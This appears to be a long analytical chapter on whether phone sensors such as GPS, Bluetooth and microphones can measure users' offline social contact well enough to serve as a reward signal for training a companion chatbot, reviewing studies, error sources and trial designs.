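Passive sensing produces incomplete data too. Kiang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Sociodemographic characteristics of missing data in digital phenotyping*, examined records from 211 people in six studies that used Beiwe. At the start of a study, phones failed to collect about 27% of the expected GPS data and about 19% of the expected movement data. The missing share of GPS data grew by 0.9% a week, which would raise it from 27% to about 43% if it continued for a year.

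Some gaps in GPS data are deliberate. Constant readings drain the battery, so a researcher might set the phone to record for one minute in every ten, which gives 2.4 hours of data a day. Other gaps occur because people let their phones run out of power, switch off location or delete the app. The phone's operating system may also block readings to save power, under rules its maker usually doesn't publish. In the 2015 study by Saeb and colleagues, only 18 of the 40 participants had usable GPS data after two weeks, partly because an early version of the app had trouble connecting to the server.

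Gaps in location data are most misleading when they coincide with social contact. Suppose a woman spends 14 hours of a Saturday at home and 10 at a friend's party, where her phone dies after four hours. The record covers 18 hours, 14 of them at home, so she appears to have spent 78% of the day there. The true figure is 58%. Someone who turns off location before visiting a new boyfriend creates the same kind of gap on purpose.

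iPhones lost about a third less GPS data than Android phones in the analysis by Kiang and colleagues. The developer measures distance by joining up the recorded points, and a path with fewer points cuts more corners. A user who switched from Android to iPhone might therefore seem to travel further, and the model would be rewarded for the change of phone. Losses varied even more between individuals than between the two systems. Someone one standard deviation above the average lost about 2.4 times as much GPS data as a typical person. Age, gender and education made no clear difference to losses of GPS or movement data. Black participants' phones lost about 64% more movement data than White participants' phones, but the estimate is very uncertain and the cause is unknown. If the difference is real, a reward that used movement data would be less accurate for Black users.

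A developer can detect these gaps because it knows how many readings to expect. It can discard a week with too few of them, or calculate lower and upper limits as it could for missed diary prompts. Neither method helps when the user goes out without the phone. If a man leaves his phone at home and spends nine hours at the beach with friends, the record has no gaps and puts him at home the whole time. The movement data would show that the phone lay still, but it might also lie still for hours beside someone who had stayed in.

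## Detecting nearby people and conversation

Location data can place a user at a friend's address but can't show whether the friend was there. A phone's Bluetooth radio and microphone give more direct evidence of company. Bluetooth detects other people's devices, which suggests co-presence (being physically near someone), and the microphone picks up conversation. A developer could also combine both signals with location, calls and phone use in one model that estimates how lonely or sociable the user is.

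### From devices to people

Phones, watches, headphones and laptops regularly broadcast short Bluetooth messages so that other devices can find them. A phone that scans for a minute lists the devices in range, with an address and signal strength for each. The developer then has to work out how far away each device is and whether it belongs to someone the user is with.

Signal strength gives a rough distance, because a radio signal fades as it travels. A standard approximation is:

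strength at d metres = S − 10n log₁₀ d

S is the strength at one metre, and n describes how quickly the signal fades, about 2 in open space. Phones report strength in negative decibels, so −60 is stronger than −80. With n at 2, a device that reads −60 at one metre should read −66 at two metres and −80 at ten. To count only devices within two metres, the developer would ignore anything weaker than −66.

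Bodies, bags and walls also weaken the signal. If a friend sits one metre away with her phone in her back pocket and her body weakens the signal by ten decibels, the formula puts her just over three metres away. The developer would then exclude her but count a stranger holding his phone a metre and a half away.

Even an accurate distance wouldn't show whether the user is spending time with someone. On a full commuter train, a user may have forty devices in range and nobody to talk to. A colleague at the next desk with a phone, a laptop, a watch and headphones counts as four people all afternoon, even if the two never speak. A father who takes a long walk with the user but leaves his phone at home isn't counted at all. A reward based on raw device counts would be higher for the train ride than for the walk.

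One way to reduce these errors is to look at how regularly each device appears. Doryab, Villalba and colleagues (2019) did this in *Identifying Behavioral Phenotypes of Loneliness and Social Isolation with Passive Sensing*, with students whose phones scanned every ten minutes for a semester. For each address, they calculated the number of days it appeared and its average number of appearances a day, then put the two figures on a common scale and added them to get a score. An algorithm divided the addresses into two or three groups by score. The researchers treated the highest group as the student's own devices and the lowest as strangers', and assumed that any middle group belonged to partners, roommates or classmates.

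Sorting nearby devices into close contacts and strangers by how often a phone detects them suits students who share rooms and classes better than it suits most adults. A neighbour's television detected through the wall every evening could be classed as a close contact, while a best friend who visits every other Sunday would probably be classed as a stranger. Many phones also now change the address they broadcast about every fifteen minutes to prevent tracking, so one friend at a three-hour dinner could look like a dozen strangers. Users could list their friends' devices, but then the friends would have to take part in the data collection too.

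### Do the counts match?

Willinger and Stieger (2025), in *Bluetooth-sensed social presence is associated with immediate vigor and delayed fatigue*, compared the number of Bluetooth devices nearby with participants' own counts of the people around them. Four times a day for two weeks, an app prompted 80 adults to rate their mood and say how many people they knew, and how many they didn't, were within two metres. Participants also pressed a button to start a 60-second Bluetooth scan. On average, the scans found 34.1 devices and participants reported 2.0 people. The median scan found ten devices, so a minority of scans in crowded places raised the average.

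The two counts related to mood in much the same way. When more devices or people than usual were around, participants felt slightly less dejected (by 0.06 standard deviations per standard deviation increase in either count) and slightly more vigorous (0.08 for devices and 0.09 for people). Both counts also predicted slightly more fatigue at the next prompt. Willinger and Stieger describe the similarity as "remarkable convergence" that supports the use of Bluetooth counts.

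But two measures can have similar correlations with mood without agreeing with each other. If one has a correlation of 0.08 with vigour and the other 0.09, the correlation between them could be anything from −0.98 to 1. For instance, both counts might rise when people leave the house, and leaving the house might improve their mood regardless of who is around.

The paper's direct comparison is better evidence. With both counts on a logarithmic scale, the number of devices predicted the number of people with a standardised coefficient of 0.65. The model gave each participant their own baseline, so the coefficient mostly reflects changes within a person. The relationship is fairly strong for such a crude method.

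However, the comparison used the total number of people, strangers included, so it shows that Bluetooth tracks how crowded a place is. Someone drinking coffee alone in a busy café would have a high count on both measures. The participants also started every scan themselves while answering a questionnaire, so the study can't show how accurate background scans would be. Background scans would also cover the dinners and weddings at which people ignore their phones. Willinger and Stieger caution that the correlation doesn't prove either measure accurate.

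### Listening for conversation

A microphone can help to distinguish the person alone in the café from the one talking with a friend. Software on the phone can do this without keeping a recording:

1. It takes in a short stretch of sound and calculates a few properties, such as loudness and pitch.
2. A classifier, a model that someone has trained on labelled examples, marks the stretch as voice, noise or silence.
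3. The software joins nearby stretches of voice into a conversation.
4. It saves the times at which the conversation started and ended, and deletes the sound.

Sandstrom, Tseng and colleagues (2016), in *Talking Less during Social Interactions Predicts Enjoyment*, also estimated who was speaking. Their app stored the volume and pitch of speech but not the information needed to recognise words. They divided each conversation into four levels of loudness and treated the loudest as the phone rubbing against clothing, the next as the person carrying it, the third as everyone else, and the quietest as silence. At first they misclassified the participant's quieter moments as another speaker, which they fixed by assuming that nobody speaks for less than 1.5 seconds at a time. This assumption probably also removed many short replies.

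Only 36 of the 60 recruits provided enough usable data. Nine were excluded because of corrupted files, and four withdrew because the app filled their phones and drained the batteries. The researchers kept 473 conversations and discarded 65 with suspicious values, including 14 in which the participant appeared to talk the whole time. A developer today would probably lose less data to technical faults, since this was a small research app running on a wide range of older phones.

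People enjoyed a conversation more when they did less of the talking. Enjoyment fell by 0.19 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in a person's share of the talking. The length of the conversation was almost unrelated to enjoyment (−0.002). The study was exploratory, but it suggests that minutes of talk measure the amount of contact and are a poor measure of its quality.

*Modeling social interaction dynamics measured with smartphone sensors* (Elmer and Lodder, 2022) used the same kind of classifier to study loneliness. The data came from a 2013 study of a computer science class at Dartmouth College, in which students carried phones with a sensing app for ten weeks. The analysis covered 45 students and 74,645 detected interactions, about 27 per student per day, which lasted ten minutes on average. The data exclude lectures and class meetings. Some of these interactions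 were probably parts of one longer conversation, because a phone in a backpack can lose the sound and pick it up again, so total minutes are a safer measure than the number of conversations.

Elmer and Lodder found that lonelier students did not start conversations less often. Of the three types of loneliness they measured, only relational loneliness, the feeling of lacking friends or a group to belong to, predicted shorter conversations. Students at the top of that scale were about 35% more likely than those at the bottom to leave a conversation at any given moment. A single overall loneliness score predicted neither the frequency nor the length of conversations. The study included only 45 students from one class, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

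### What the classifier gets wrong

Elmer and Lodder cite two checks of accuracy. In one, 14% of detected conversations were missing from people's own reports. The researchers who ran it blamed sounds such as television, but people may have forgotten to report some real conversations, so the share of false detections may be lower than 14%. The figure also doesn't measure how many real conversations the classifier missed.

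The other check found that similar algorithms correctly identified up to 92% of interactions. Even a classifier that good could be misleading about people who rarely talk to anyone. For example, a classifier might detect 92% of the time a user spends talking but mistake 8% of the remaining time for talk. Over a 16-hour day, it would record about 4.6 hours of talk for a user who talks for four hours, and about one of those recorded hours would be false. For a user who talks for half an hour, it would record about 1.7 hours, nearly three-quarters of it false. The first user talks eight times as much as the second, but the record would show less than three times as much. The difference would be smaller still if the second user kept the television on for company.

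Voice chatbots create a further problem that hardly arose in 2013. Elmer and Lodder treat a detected conversation as evidence that people are talking in each other's physical presence, but users can now hold long spoken conversations with a chatbot, and a classifier that detects voices has no basis for excluding them. Suppose a woman talks with her sister in person for an hour a day, then starts talking aloud to a chatbot for 40 minutes a day, and her time with her sister falls to 40 minutes. Her contact has fallen by a third, but the microphone records 80 minutes of conversation, a rise of a third, so the developer would be rewarding the model for displacing time with her sister.

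When a user talks aloud with the chatbot, what the microphone records depends on how she listens to it. If the chatbot's voice comes through the phone's loudspeaker, the classifier receives two alternating voices, as it would when two people talk. A method that identifies the user by loudness could label the chatbot's voice as hers, because the loudspeaker is so close to the microphone. If she wears earphones, the microphone picks up only her half of the conversation, as in a phone call.

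The chatbot's developer can subtract the minutes users spend in its own voice mode from the detected conversation time, but it has no record of the time they spend talking to a competitor's chatbot or a smart speaker. Before using audio in a reward, the developer would need to run the classifier while volunteers talk to several voice products, to test whether it mistakes this speech for conversation between people.

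The microphone also misses contact that makes no sound. It would detect no conversation when a deaf user signs with friends all evening, or when someone keeps up with family by text.

### Recorders that people wear

A device on the user's clothes picks up speech more clearly than a phone in a bag. Psychologists have long used the electronically activated recorder, which saves brief snippets of sound during the day for researchers to code. In a study of 256 people by Sun, Harris and Vazire, the recorder and the diary prompts agreed only moderately. A 2023 review by Langener and colleagues gives the correlations as 0.39 for when participants were interacting and 0.31 for how deep their conversations were. These figures don't show which measure was wrong. Some of the disagreement may come from text conversations, which count in a diary but make no sound.

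Companies have begun selling wearable recorders to the public. Plaud's NotePin clips to clothing and transcribes and summarizes meetings and conversations. Bee, which Amazon bought in 2025, makes a wristband that does something similar throughout the wearer's day. The Friend pendant is closest to the proposal because its companion chatbot listens to the wearer's surroundings and comments on them by text message.

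Transcripts could solve some of the problems of simple classifiers. A language model could probably tell a conversation with a sister from a television drama, and an argument from a joke. But a transcript contains everything the people around the user said, while a classifier needs to store only the times a conversation started and ended.

Automatic transcription doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In one recorder study in the review by Langener and colleagues, the researchers assumed without checking that somebody was speaking whenever Google's transcription software produced text, so a news broadcast would also have counted. Wearers are also likely to take a recorder off or switch it off on intimate occasions or when a friend objects, so the recordings may miss some of their closest contact.

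### Combining the signals

Each signal fails in a different way, so a model that combines several could in principle correct some of the errors. Doryab and colleagues, for example, collected 16 weeks of phone and Fitbit data from 160 first-year students at an American university and tried to predict which were lonely at the end of the semester.

The researchers first turned the recordings into features, such as the number of strangers' devices nearby on weekday evenings. They calculated these for different parts of the day, for weekdays and weekends, and for the whole semester, each half and each week, which produced 77,805 features. They then built seven models, one each for Bluetooth, calls, campus map, location, phone use, sleep and steps. Each model selected its most useful features and estimated the probability that a student was lonely. A final model combined those probabilities into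 one prediction. To test the system, the researchers repeatedly trained it on all the students but one and predicted whether the remaining student was lonely.

Some features combined data from different sensors. Doryab and colleagues counted a student as socialising if they spent at least 20 minutes in a residential building or green space and the microphone detected "human voice or noise" for at least 80% of that time. Combining place and sound is sensible because it excludes lectures, but a student playing loud music alone in a dormitory room would also meet this definition.

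The combined model correctly classified 80.2% of students as having high or low loneliness, clearly better than the 58.8% that guessing "high" for everyone would have achieved. However, each sensor's model used only 106 to 115 students after the researchers removed those with too many gaps in their data. The researchers also tried 120 combinations of sensors and reported the best results, which favours combinations that did well by luck.

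Detecting change over the semester matters more for a reward, but here the paper's method was only about as accurate as guessing "no change" for every student. The paper reports 88.4% accuracy in detecting whether a student's loneliness category rose, fell or stayed the same. By its count, six of the 160 students moved from low to high and seven from high to low, so guessing "no change" would have been right 92% of the time. Those counts don't fit the paper's totals, in which the high group shrinks from 102 students to 94. If six students moved up and fourteen moved down, the totals would fit, and guessing "no change" would still have been right 87.5% of the time.

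Other studies of loneliness are smaller. *Objective monitoring of loneliness levels using smart devices* followed 30 students for two months with phones, watches and rings, and Haucke and colleagues report its accuracy as up to 82%. Doryab and colleagues mention a two-week study of nine students that reported 90% accuracy, but they doubt that its result would hold for other people.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness*, predicted a loneliness score instead of a category. They recruited 151 students in Melbourne but had enough data for only 88. On a scale from 8 to 32, the model's predictions were off by an average of 3.29 points in the middle of the semester and 3.98 at the end. If students' scores had a standard deviation of five points, predicting the average score for everyone would be off by about four points, roughly the same as the model's error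 at the end of the semester.

Wu and colleagues also gave a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a description of the data from one sensor at a time and asked it to fill in the loneliness questionnaire as the student would. Its predictions were off by 7.4 to 11.1 points on average, depending on the sensor, and it overestimated loneliness with every sensor. It did better with records of when students charged their phones (7.4) than with their call logs (9.7). When the researchers also supplied the student's data and answers from earlier in the semester, the errors fell to between 5.2 and 7.2 points. These results don't support a chatbot company using its own model to read users' sensor data, even though this needs no special training.

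### Meeting new people

A model that works for the students it was trained on may fail for other people. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, tested this with four datasets that they collected at one American university, one each spring from 2018 to 2021. The data cover 497 people, some of whom took part in more than one year, and include location, phone use, Bluetooth, calls, activity and sleep. The researchers ran 18 published algorithms to predict whether a student had at least mild symptoms of depression. They scored each algorithm by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for students with symptoms and its accuracy for students without them, so guessing scores 0.5.

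| Algorithm | Later weeks of the same year | A year not used in training | Same students in another year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best within one year | 0.691 | 0.502 | 0.494 |
| Second best within one year | 0.649 | 0.536 | 0.545 |
| Best on a new year (the researchers' own) | 0.626 | 0.547 | 0.573 |
| Location and screen features from Saeb and colleagues | 0.557 | 0.536 | 0.565 |

The algorithm that did best within a year did no better than guessing on a year it had not seen. The best result any algorithm achieved on a new year was 0.547, which Xu and colleagues call far from practical use. One of the years began just after the 2020 national lockdown, when students' daily steps fell by nearly half and Bluetooth data suggested fewer social gatherings. But the algorithms also did poorly when the researchers trained them on some people's data from one year and tested them on the same people's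 data from another.

The scores within one year may be misleading. In that test, the researchers trained on the first 80% of each student's data and tested on the rest, so the same students appeared in both. An algorithm could have learned to recognise a student's routine and repeat that student's earlier answer. Routines are distinctive enough for this, since a simple model given ten days of data from each student in each year could pick the right student out of 705 about 26% of the time. A reward signal that worked this way would give a user roughly the same score every week, even if their social life changed.

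These tests concern depression. Loneliness or time with people might be easier to detect across groups, because the Bluetooth counts and call logs in the data reflect social contact more directly than mood. But loneliness models use the same sensors and mostly the same kind of participants. The review *Loneliness and Social Isolation Detection Using Passive Sensing Techniques* found that 17 of 29 studies looked at younger people.

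Later work has found smaller but still substantial losses. *Metaheuristic-optimized cross-modal attention networks for multimodal mental health assessment in college students* describes a model that detected depression with 87.4% accuracy in a test on seven students, a figure the paper calls misleading. On a second dataset, accuracy fell to 72.3%, then rose to 83.9% after the model was adjusted with some of the new data. The paper concludes that a model needs calibration at each institution, but both datasets come from Dartmouth, so the second only tested the model on new students at the same college. Moving to a different country or age group could be harder. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which location predicted depression substantially worse in a large, varied sample than in a smaller group of students.

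Some researchers therefore recommend narrower models. *Beyond Detection* suggests that training and testing on a particular population may be more practical than building one model for everybody. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* reports that its general models of people's mood performed poorly, and treats them as a baseline for personalised ones. A personalised model learns from the user's own answers, so the developer would still have to send questionnaires, at least at first and probably again whenever the user moved house or changed jobs.

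Ji and colleagues give a language model a person's earlier questionnaire score, sensor data from two periods and summaries of published research, then ask it whether the person's symptoms have improved, stayed the same or got worse. The system uses no answers from other people. Ji and colleagues report that it does as well as or better than the best models trained on labelled data, but GLOBEM's results suggest that such models can be a weak baseline. The system predicts depression and anxiety from sleep, activity, movement and phone use, and doesn't use Bluetooth or sound.

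### Checking against real contact

Many researchers have used sensor data to measure social life without testing whether it does. Langener and colleagues found 12 studies that relied only on sensors, excluding those with audio recorders. Six of them did not show how their data related to the participants' social environment. One of the six used location and movement as signs of social interaction, and another used the number of contacts to measure the size of a person's social network. Either measure could be reasonable, but a developer who used it as a reward signal would be relying on an untested assumption.

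In studies that compare measures of social interaction, which one works best depends on who is studied. Langener and colleagues describe one study in which the distance people travelled correlated at 0.6 with their number of interactions among healthy participants, but at only 0.07 among people with schizophrenia. Audio measures did better for the people with schizophrenia, correlating at about 0.5 with their diary answers. A company with millions of users would have both groups on its app and usually wouldn't know which group a user was in.

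The table lists the main errors that would result from using each signal to measure contact. A false positive is contact that appears in the data but didn't happen, and a false negative is contact that happened but doesn't appear in the data.

| Signal | What it detects | Main false positive | Main false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Places the user's phone goes | An afternoon alone in a library | Friends who visit the user at home |
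| Call and text logs | Ordinary calls and texts | Delivery drivers and time on hold | Meetings in person and calls through messaging apps |
| Time in messaging apps | Use of the app | Reading old group messages | Meetings in person |
| Bluetooth | Devices nearby | Strangers on a train | A friend without a phone |
| Microphone classifier | Voices near the phone | Television, or talking aloud to a chatbot | Talk while the phone is in a bag or another room |
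| Wearable recorder | Speech near the wearer, often with its content | Speech from a television or video | Occasions when the wearer takes it off |
| Combined model | Patterns that went with loneliness or sociability in the people used for training | An isolated user whose routine resembles that of sociable people in the training data | A sociable user with an unusual routine, such as a nurse on night shifts |

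## Turning a noisy measure into a reward

Even a measure without these errors would reach the developer late, and most of its variation would have nothing to do with the chatbot. Training adjusts a model reply by reply, but a measure of contact gives one number per user per week.

### One week, many causes

The man who dreaded his sister's birthday usually spends four hours a week with friends and family, and spent six in the week of the party. Suppose the two extra hours came about like this:

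| Cause | Change in hours |
|---|---|
| His sister's birthday party | +3 |
| A friend caught flu and cancelled dinner | −2 |
| A deadline at work passed, so he had time for a drink with a friend | +0.5 |
| The chatbot suggested ringing his father, and he did | +0.5 |
| Total | +2 |

The developer sees only the total. If the party had fallen a week later, the same replies would have been followed by a one-hour drop, and training would have made those replies less likely.

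The developer must also divide the +2 among everything the model wrote that week, perhaps 120 replies in nine conversations. If every reply gets equal credit, the suggestion to ring his father gets no more than a reply that converted cups to grams. The developer could instead use discounting, which gives a reply less credit the longer ago the model wrote it. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, a reply from the day before has a weight of 0.9 and one from three weeks before has 0.9²¹, or about 0.11.

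Discounting suits effects that fade quickly. But if the model suggests joining a choir, the user may not make a friend there for two months, and by then the suggestion has a weight of about 0.002. A discount factor closer to 1 would give the suggestion more credit for the friendship, but it would also add noise from unrelated events in those two months, such as birthdays, colds and bank holidays. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the same trade-off for a phone app that encourages walking. Looking further ahead captures more of a message's effect, but it makes the estimates more variable and learning slower.

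Developers can get round this by training on a quicker signal, and Anderson and colleagues argue that training shifts toward quicker signals by itself. As feedback becomes sparser and noisier, the model learns mostly from whatever signal is plentiful. A company that added a weekly contact score to the ratings it already collects could end up training almost entirely on ratings. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) lists relational health among four areas in which current reward models often miss long-term effects.

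### What noise costs

Let d be the true difference in contact between users of two models, in standard deviations, and let r be the reliability of the measure. Random error doesn't change the difference between the two averages, but it spreads the individual scores out. The recorded variance is the true variance divided by r, so:

visible effect = d√r

Suppose users' weekly hours with other people have a standard deviation of 10, and the better model adds 1.5 hours. The effect size d is then 0.15. If the reliability r is 0.5, the recorded hours have a standard deviation of 14.1, which reduces the measured effect size to 0.106.

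The number of users the developer needs in each group is roughly:

n = 15.7 / (visible effect)²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 is the cut-off for significance at the usual 5% level, the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real effect, and the 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages.

| True effect (d) | Reliability (r) | Visible effect | Users per group | Chance that a user of the better model scores higher |
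|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.150 | 700 | 54% |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.106 | 1,400 | 53% |
| 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 4,800 | 52% |
| 0.015 | 1 | 0.015 | 70,000 | 50.4% |
| 0.015 | 0.5 | 0.011 | 140,000 | 50.3% |
| 0.015 | 0.14 | 0.006 | 480,000 | 50.2% |

A measure with a reliability of 0.14 correlates at 0.38 with the truth. The review by Parry and colleagues found the same correlation between people's reports of their phone and social media use and their logged use.

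The 0.15 is roughly the gap in daily interactions in the deactivation trial, and the 0.015 is the smaller difference one might expect between two versions of a chatbot. The trial's figure came from noisy diary answers. If their reliability was 0.5, the true effect was about 0.22.

Averaging over several weeks makes the measure more reliable. If one week has a reliability of r, the average of k weeks has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Averaging four weeks therefore raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.8, and the developer needs about 870 users per group instead of 1,400. Averaging reduces only errors that vary from week to week, so it doesn't correct for a user who always forgets to count phone calls.

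Waiting can also help because an effect may grow over time. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, the gap in daily interactions between groups grew by 0.014 standard deviations a day. If it grew steadily, it was about 0.06 at the start of the fortnight and 0.24 at the end. A developer would need about 4,400 users per group to detect the gap at the start, but only about 270 at the end. However, a longer wait also means more conversations take place between the reply and the measurement.

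These formulas assume that errors are random and the same for both models. If one model changes how users answer, adding users only makes the developer more confident in the wrong result.

### Rewarding each conversation

The most ambitious use of the measure would be to score individual conversations. Suppose a user has twenty conversations in two weeks and the 0.15 is shared equally among them, so each accounts for 0.0075. Even with a perfect measure, there would be only a 50.2% chance that someone who had the better version of one conversation would record more contact than someone who had the worse version. A training label based on that comparison would be nearly random.

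Even a very small effect can be detected with enough users. Finding an effect of 0.0075 would take about 280,000 users per group, or 560,000 if the measure's reliability is 0.5. The largest chatbot companies have that many. However, the calculation assumes that the developer is testing one known difference, such as whether the model asks about plans with friends, and that it randomly assigned users to versions. If it instead collects conversations and looks up the social contact that followed, the results will be misleading.

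A user's message often predicts how sociable their coming week will be. Someone who asks what to cook for eight friends on Saturday is about to have a sociable weekend, whatever the chatbot replies. Someone who writes that his flatmate has moved out is probably about to have a quiet one. A method that rewarded replies according to how sociable the following week was would reinforce giving the first user a recipe and penalise offering the second sympathy, though neither reply may have affected how much the user socialised.

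HeartSteps, the walking app, shows how to avoid this. In its first trial, 37 inactive adults used the app for six weeks. Five times a day, it chose at random between a suggestion to walk (30% of the time), a suggestion to break up sitting (30%) and no message (40%). *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports 7,770 of these decisions. Because the app chose at random, each participant served as their own comparison. Suggestions to walk significantly increased the number of steps in the next half hour. Suggestions to break up sitting had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

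The second version of HeartSteps learned as it went, using the logarithm of the number of steps in the 30 minutes after each decision as its reward. Liao and colleagues designed the algorithm to model the difference a message makes separately from how much the person would have walked anyway. That baseline is hard to model because it depends on things such as the weather and the person's job. With this method, called action-centring, the algorithm can get the baseline wrong and still learn when messages help.

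The algorithm also had to account for messages that help at first but annoy users later. In the first trial, suggestions had lost their effect as the study went on. Liao and colleagues gave each user a "dosage" score, which the app multiplied by 0.95 at every decision and raised by one whenever it had sent something. The app then estimated how much future harm another message would do at that dosage, and was less likely to send one if the expected benefit did not exceed that harm. A chatbot would need something similar, because asking every evening whether the user has rung a friend could increase contact in the first week but drive people to turn the chatbot off in the third.

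To apply the HeartSteps method to social contact, the chatbot would choose at random between two suitable kinds of reply, and the developer would compare the contact that followed each. The obstacle is the delay in measuring contact. HeartSteps had a result for every decision, but if the chatbot made five decisions a day and contact were measured weekly, the developer would have only one result for every 35 decisions.

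### Rewarding each user's trend

A developer could instead compare each user's contact with their own past and reward the model when it rises. Sociable people would then earn the model nothing merely by being sociable. The cost is that a change between two noisy scores is noisier than either of them. If c is the correlation between users' recorded scores in the two weeks, then:

reliability of the change = (r − c) / (1 − c)

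Suppose the weekly scores have a reliability, r, of 0.5, and users' true hours in one week correlate at 0.8 with their true hours in the next. The recorded scores then correlate at 0.4, and the reliability of the change from one week to the next is 0.1 / 0.6, or 0.17. If the developer rewards that change, five-sixths of the variation in the reward would be error.

A user's social activity can also rise without any help from the app. People are more likely to start using a companion app in a bad month than a good one, and better months tend to follow bad ones. This is called regression to the mean. Google's trial of exercise messages for Fitbit users, reported in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), gives an idea of its size. The researchers enrolled adults who said they walked less than 8,000 steps a day, and analysed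 7,711 of them. These participants averaged about 5,600 steps a day in the month before the trial. In the first month, the control group, who received no messages, averaged 6,050.

That is a rise of about 400 steps a day with no intervention. Regression to the mean probably explains part of it, since Google had selected people with low counts. Spring may also have contributed, because participants joined between February and June. People may also walk more when they have just enrolled in a walking study. A system that rewarded upward trends would have reinforced whatever the AI was doing at the time.

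Looking closely at individual users helps less than one might hope. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined the HeartSteps algorithm's forecasts for 91 users. For one user, after the first few days, the algorithm consistently forecast that sending a message was better than not sending one. For another, it forecast a benefit mostly in time slots when the person's recent walking had been steady. Both patterns look like personalization, but they can arise by luck because the algorithm makes random choices and learns from what follows. To test for this, Ghosh and colleagues simulate the users many times without the effect the algorithm seems to have learned, rerun the algorithm, and see how often equally striking patterns appear. A team could run the same test on a user whose social contact rose for eight weeks after the chatbot changed its tone.

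A developer could also switch each user back and forth between two versions of the chatbot and compare the weeks spent on each. The HeartSteps II trial, whose protocol is *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, randomises each participant's suggestions in this way for a year. This works for walking because a walk is over in half an hour, but social effects last longer. In the deactivation trial, participants who had given up AI for a fortnight were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group two weeks after the ban ended. If the developer alternated versions every two weeks, some of the benefit of one version would be credited to the other.

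### Comparing randomised groups

The least ambitious use of the measure is to assign users at random to two versions, measure everyone's offline social contact for a month, and release the version whose users had more. Training does not use individual scores. Flu, Christmas and regression to the mean affect both groups alike, so they don't bias the comparison.

Random assignment matters more than the quality of the measure. Suppose an app offers two characters, a patient listener and a brisk organiser. Solitary users have 6 hours of contact a week and mostly prefer the listener, while sociable users have 14 hours. The listener adds an hour a week to each user's contact and the organiser adds nothing.

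| | Listener | Organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary users' contact | 7 hours | 6 hours |
| Sociable users' contact | 15 hours | 14 hours |
| Average if users choose (listener 80% solitary, organiser 20% solitary) | 8.6 hours | 12.4 hours |
| Average if the developer assigns at random (both 50% solitary) | 11 hours | 10 hours |

When users choose their own character, the organiser appears to be ahead by 3.8 hours, although it is the worse character for everyone. The developer would reward it for having sociable users. Neither a perfectly accurate record of every user's contact nor a sample of a hundred million users would correct this error.

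In PEARL, Google randomly assigned participants to four groups. One received no messages, one received messages at random, and one received messages that matched the obstacles to exercise they had reported in a questionnaire. For the fourth, an algorithm chose each day among twelve combinations of six message themes and two times of day. Its reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours relative to the person's usual count for that time and type of day. It chose the option with the highest predicted reward 70% or 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random, so that it kept learning.

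In the first month, the algorithm's group walked 296 more steps a day than the control group, after adjusting for their starting points. That is about 0.15 standard deviations, similar to the effect that giving up AI had on daily interactions. They also walked 218 more steps a day than the group that got random messages. The questionnaire group did no better than the random group, so rules based on psychological theory were no substitute for learning from results. Users' comments suggest this was partly because some messages were only useful to people with pavements or stairs nearby. A chatbot's suggestion to drop in on a friend is likewise only useful to people with a friend nearby.

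By the second month, the algorithm's lead over random messages had shrunk to 147 steps, which could have been chance (p = 0.195 after correcting for multiple comparisons). None of the four comparisons the researchers had chosen in advance as their main test was significant. The algorithm's 210-step lead over the control group was significant, and it is the only two-month comparison in the abstract of the journal version by Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026). Google therefore could not confirm that its algorithm still beat random messages after eight weeks, even with about 1,900 people per group and a device that counts steps automatically.

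A company with far more users could detect smaller differences, but some problems remain at any scale:

- Groups may lose people at different rates, as they did in the deactivation trial. In PEARL, 13.5% of the control group withdrew, compared with 11.3% overall. The developer has to keep measuring the people who leave.
- Users know each other. If one version persuades a woman to ring her brother, and he uses the other version, both groups gain a phone call and the difference disappears. Assigning whole towns instead of individuals would reduce this, at the cost of a much less precise comparison.
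- Repeated testing produces false winners. If a developer tests twenty pairs of versions that don't differ, about one pair will appear to.

Adjusting for contact before the trial can reduce the number of users needed to 1 − c² times the original number, where c is again the correlation between earlier and later scores. Noise limits this reduction too. With a reliability of 0.5 and independent errors, c can't exceed 0.5, so the reduction is at most a quarter.

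Mitchell and colleagues' idea of a constraint suggests using contact as a floor, which means the developer has to show that a new version doesn't reduce it. A finding of "no significant difference" is poor evidence of that. With 700 users per group, the test would flag a version that reduced contact by 0.015 standard deviations about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would flag a harmless version. The developer should instead decide on the largest loss it would accept and collect enough data to rule out a larger one. For a limit of 0.015, that takes about 70,000 users per group with a perfect measure.

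Comparing groups of users can help a developer choose between finished models, but it can't show which of a model's habits made the difference. To find out, a developer could randomise a single habit, such as asking about an upcoming event, and test whether it increases contact. If it does, ordinary training can reward that habit in every reply, without waiting a week for a measurement. The developer would have to repeat the test from time to time, since a model trained hard on a habit may keep it after it stops increasing contact.

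### Dates and spare rooms

Companies have tried to learn from offline outcomes other than steps. The dating app Hinge had a version of the chatbot developer's problem, because it could see what two people did on the app but not what happened after they left it. Its founder, Justin McLeod, told VentureBeat that most matches never became dates, and that apps had no information about how the dates went. Hinge had been using an exchange of phone numbers as a proxy for a date. By that measure, according to an essay on a Harvard website, it reported that one kind of recommendation made users eight times as likely to go on a date.

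In October 2018 Hinge introduced a feature called We Met. Hinge's *What is We Met* explains that the app waits a few days after two people exchange numbers, then asks whether they went on a date and whether the other person is a type they would like to see again. The answers influence whom the app recommends next. Engadget (2018) reported that in early tests, 90% of members said their first dates were great and 72% wanted a second. Those are the company's figures, and people who had bad dates may have been less likely to answer.

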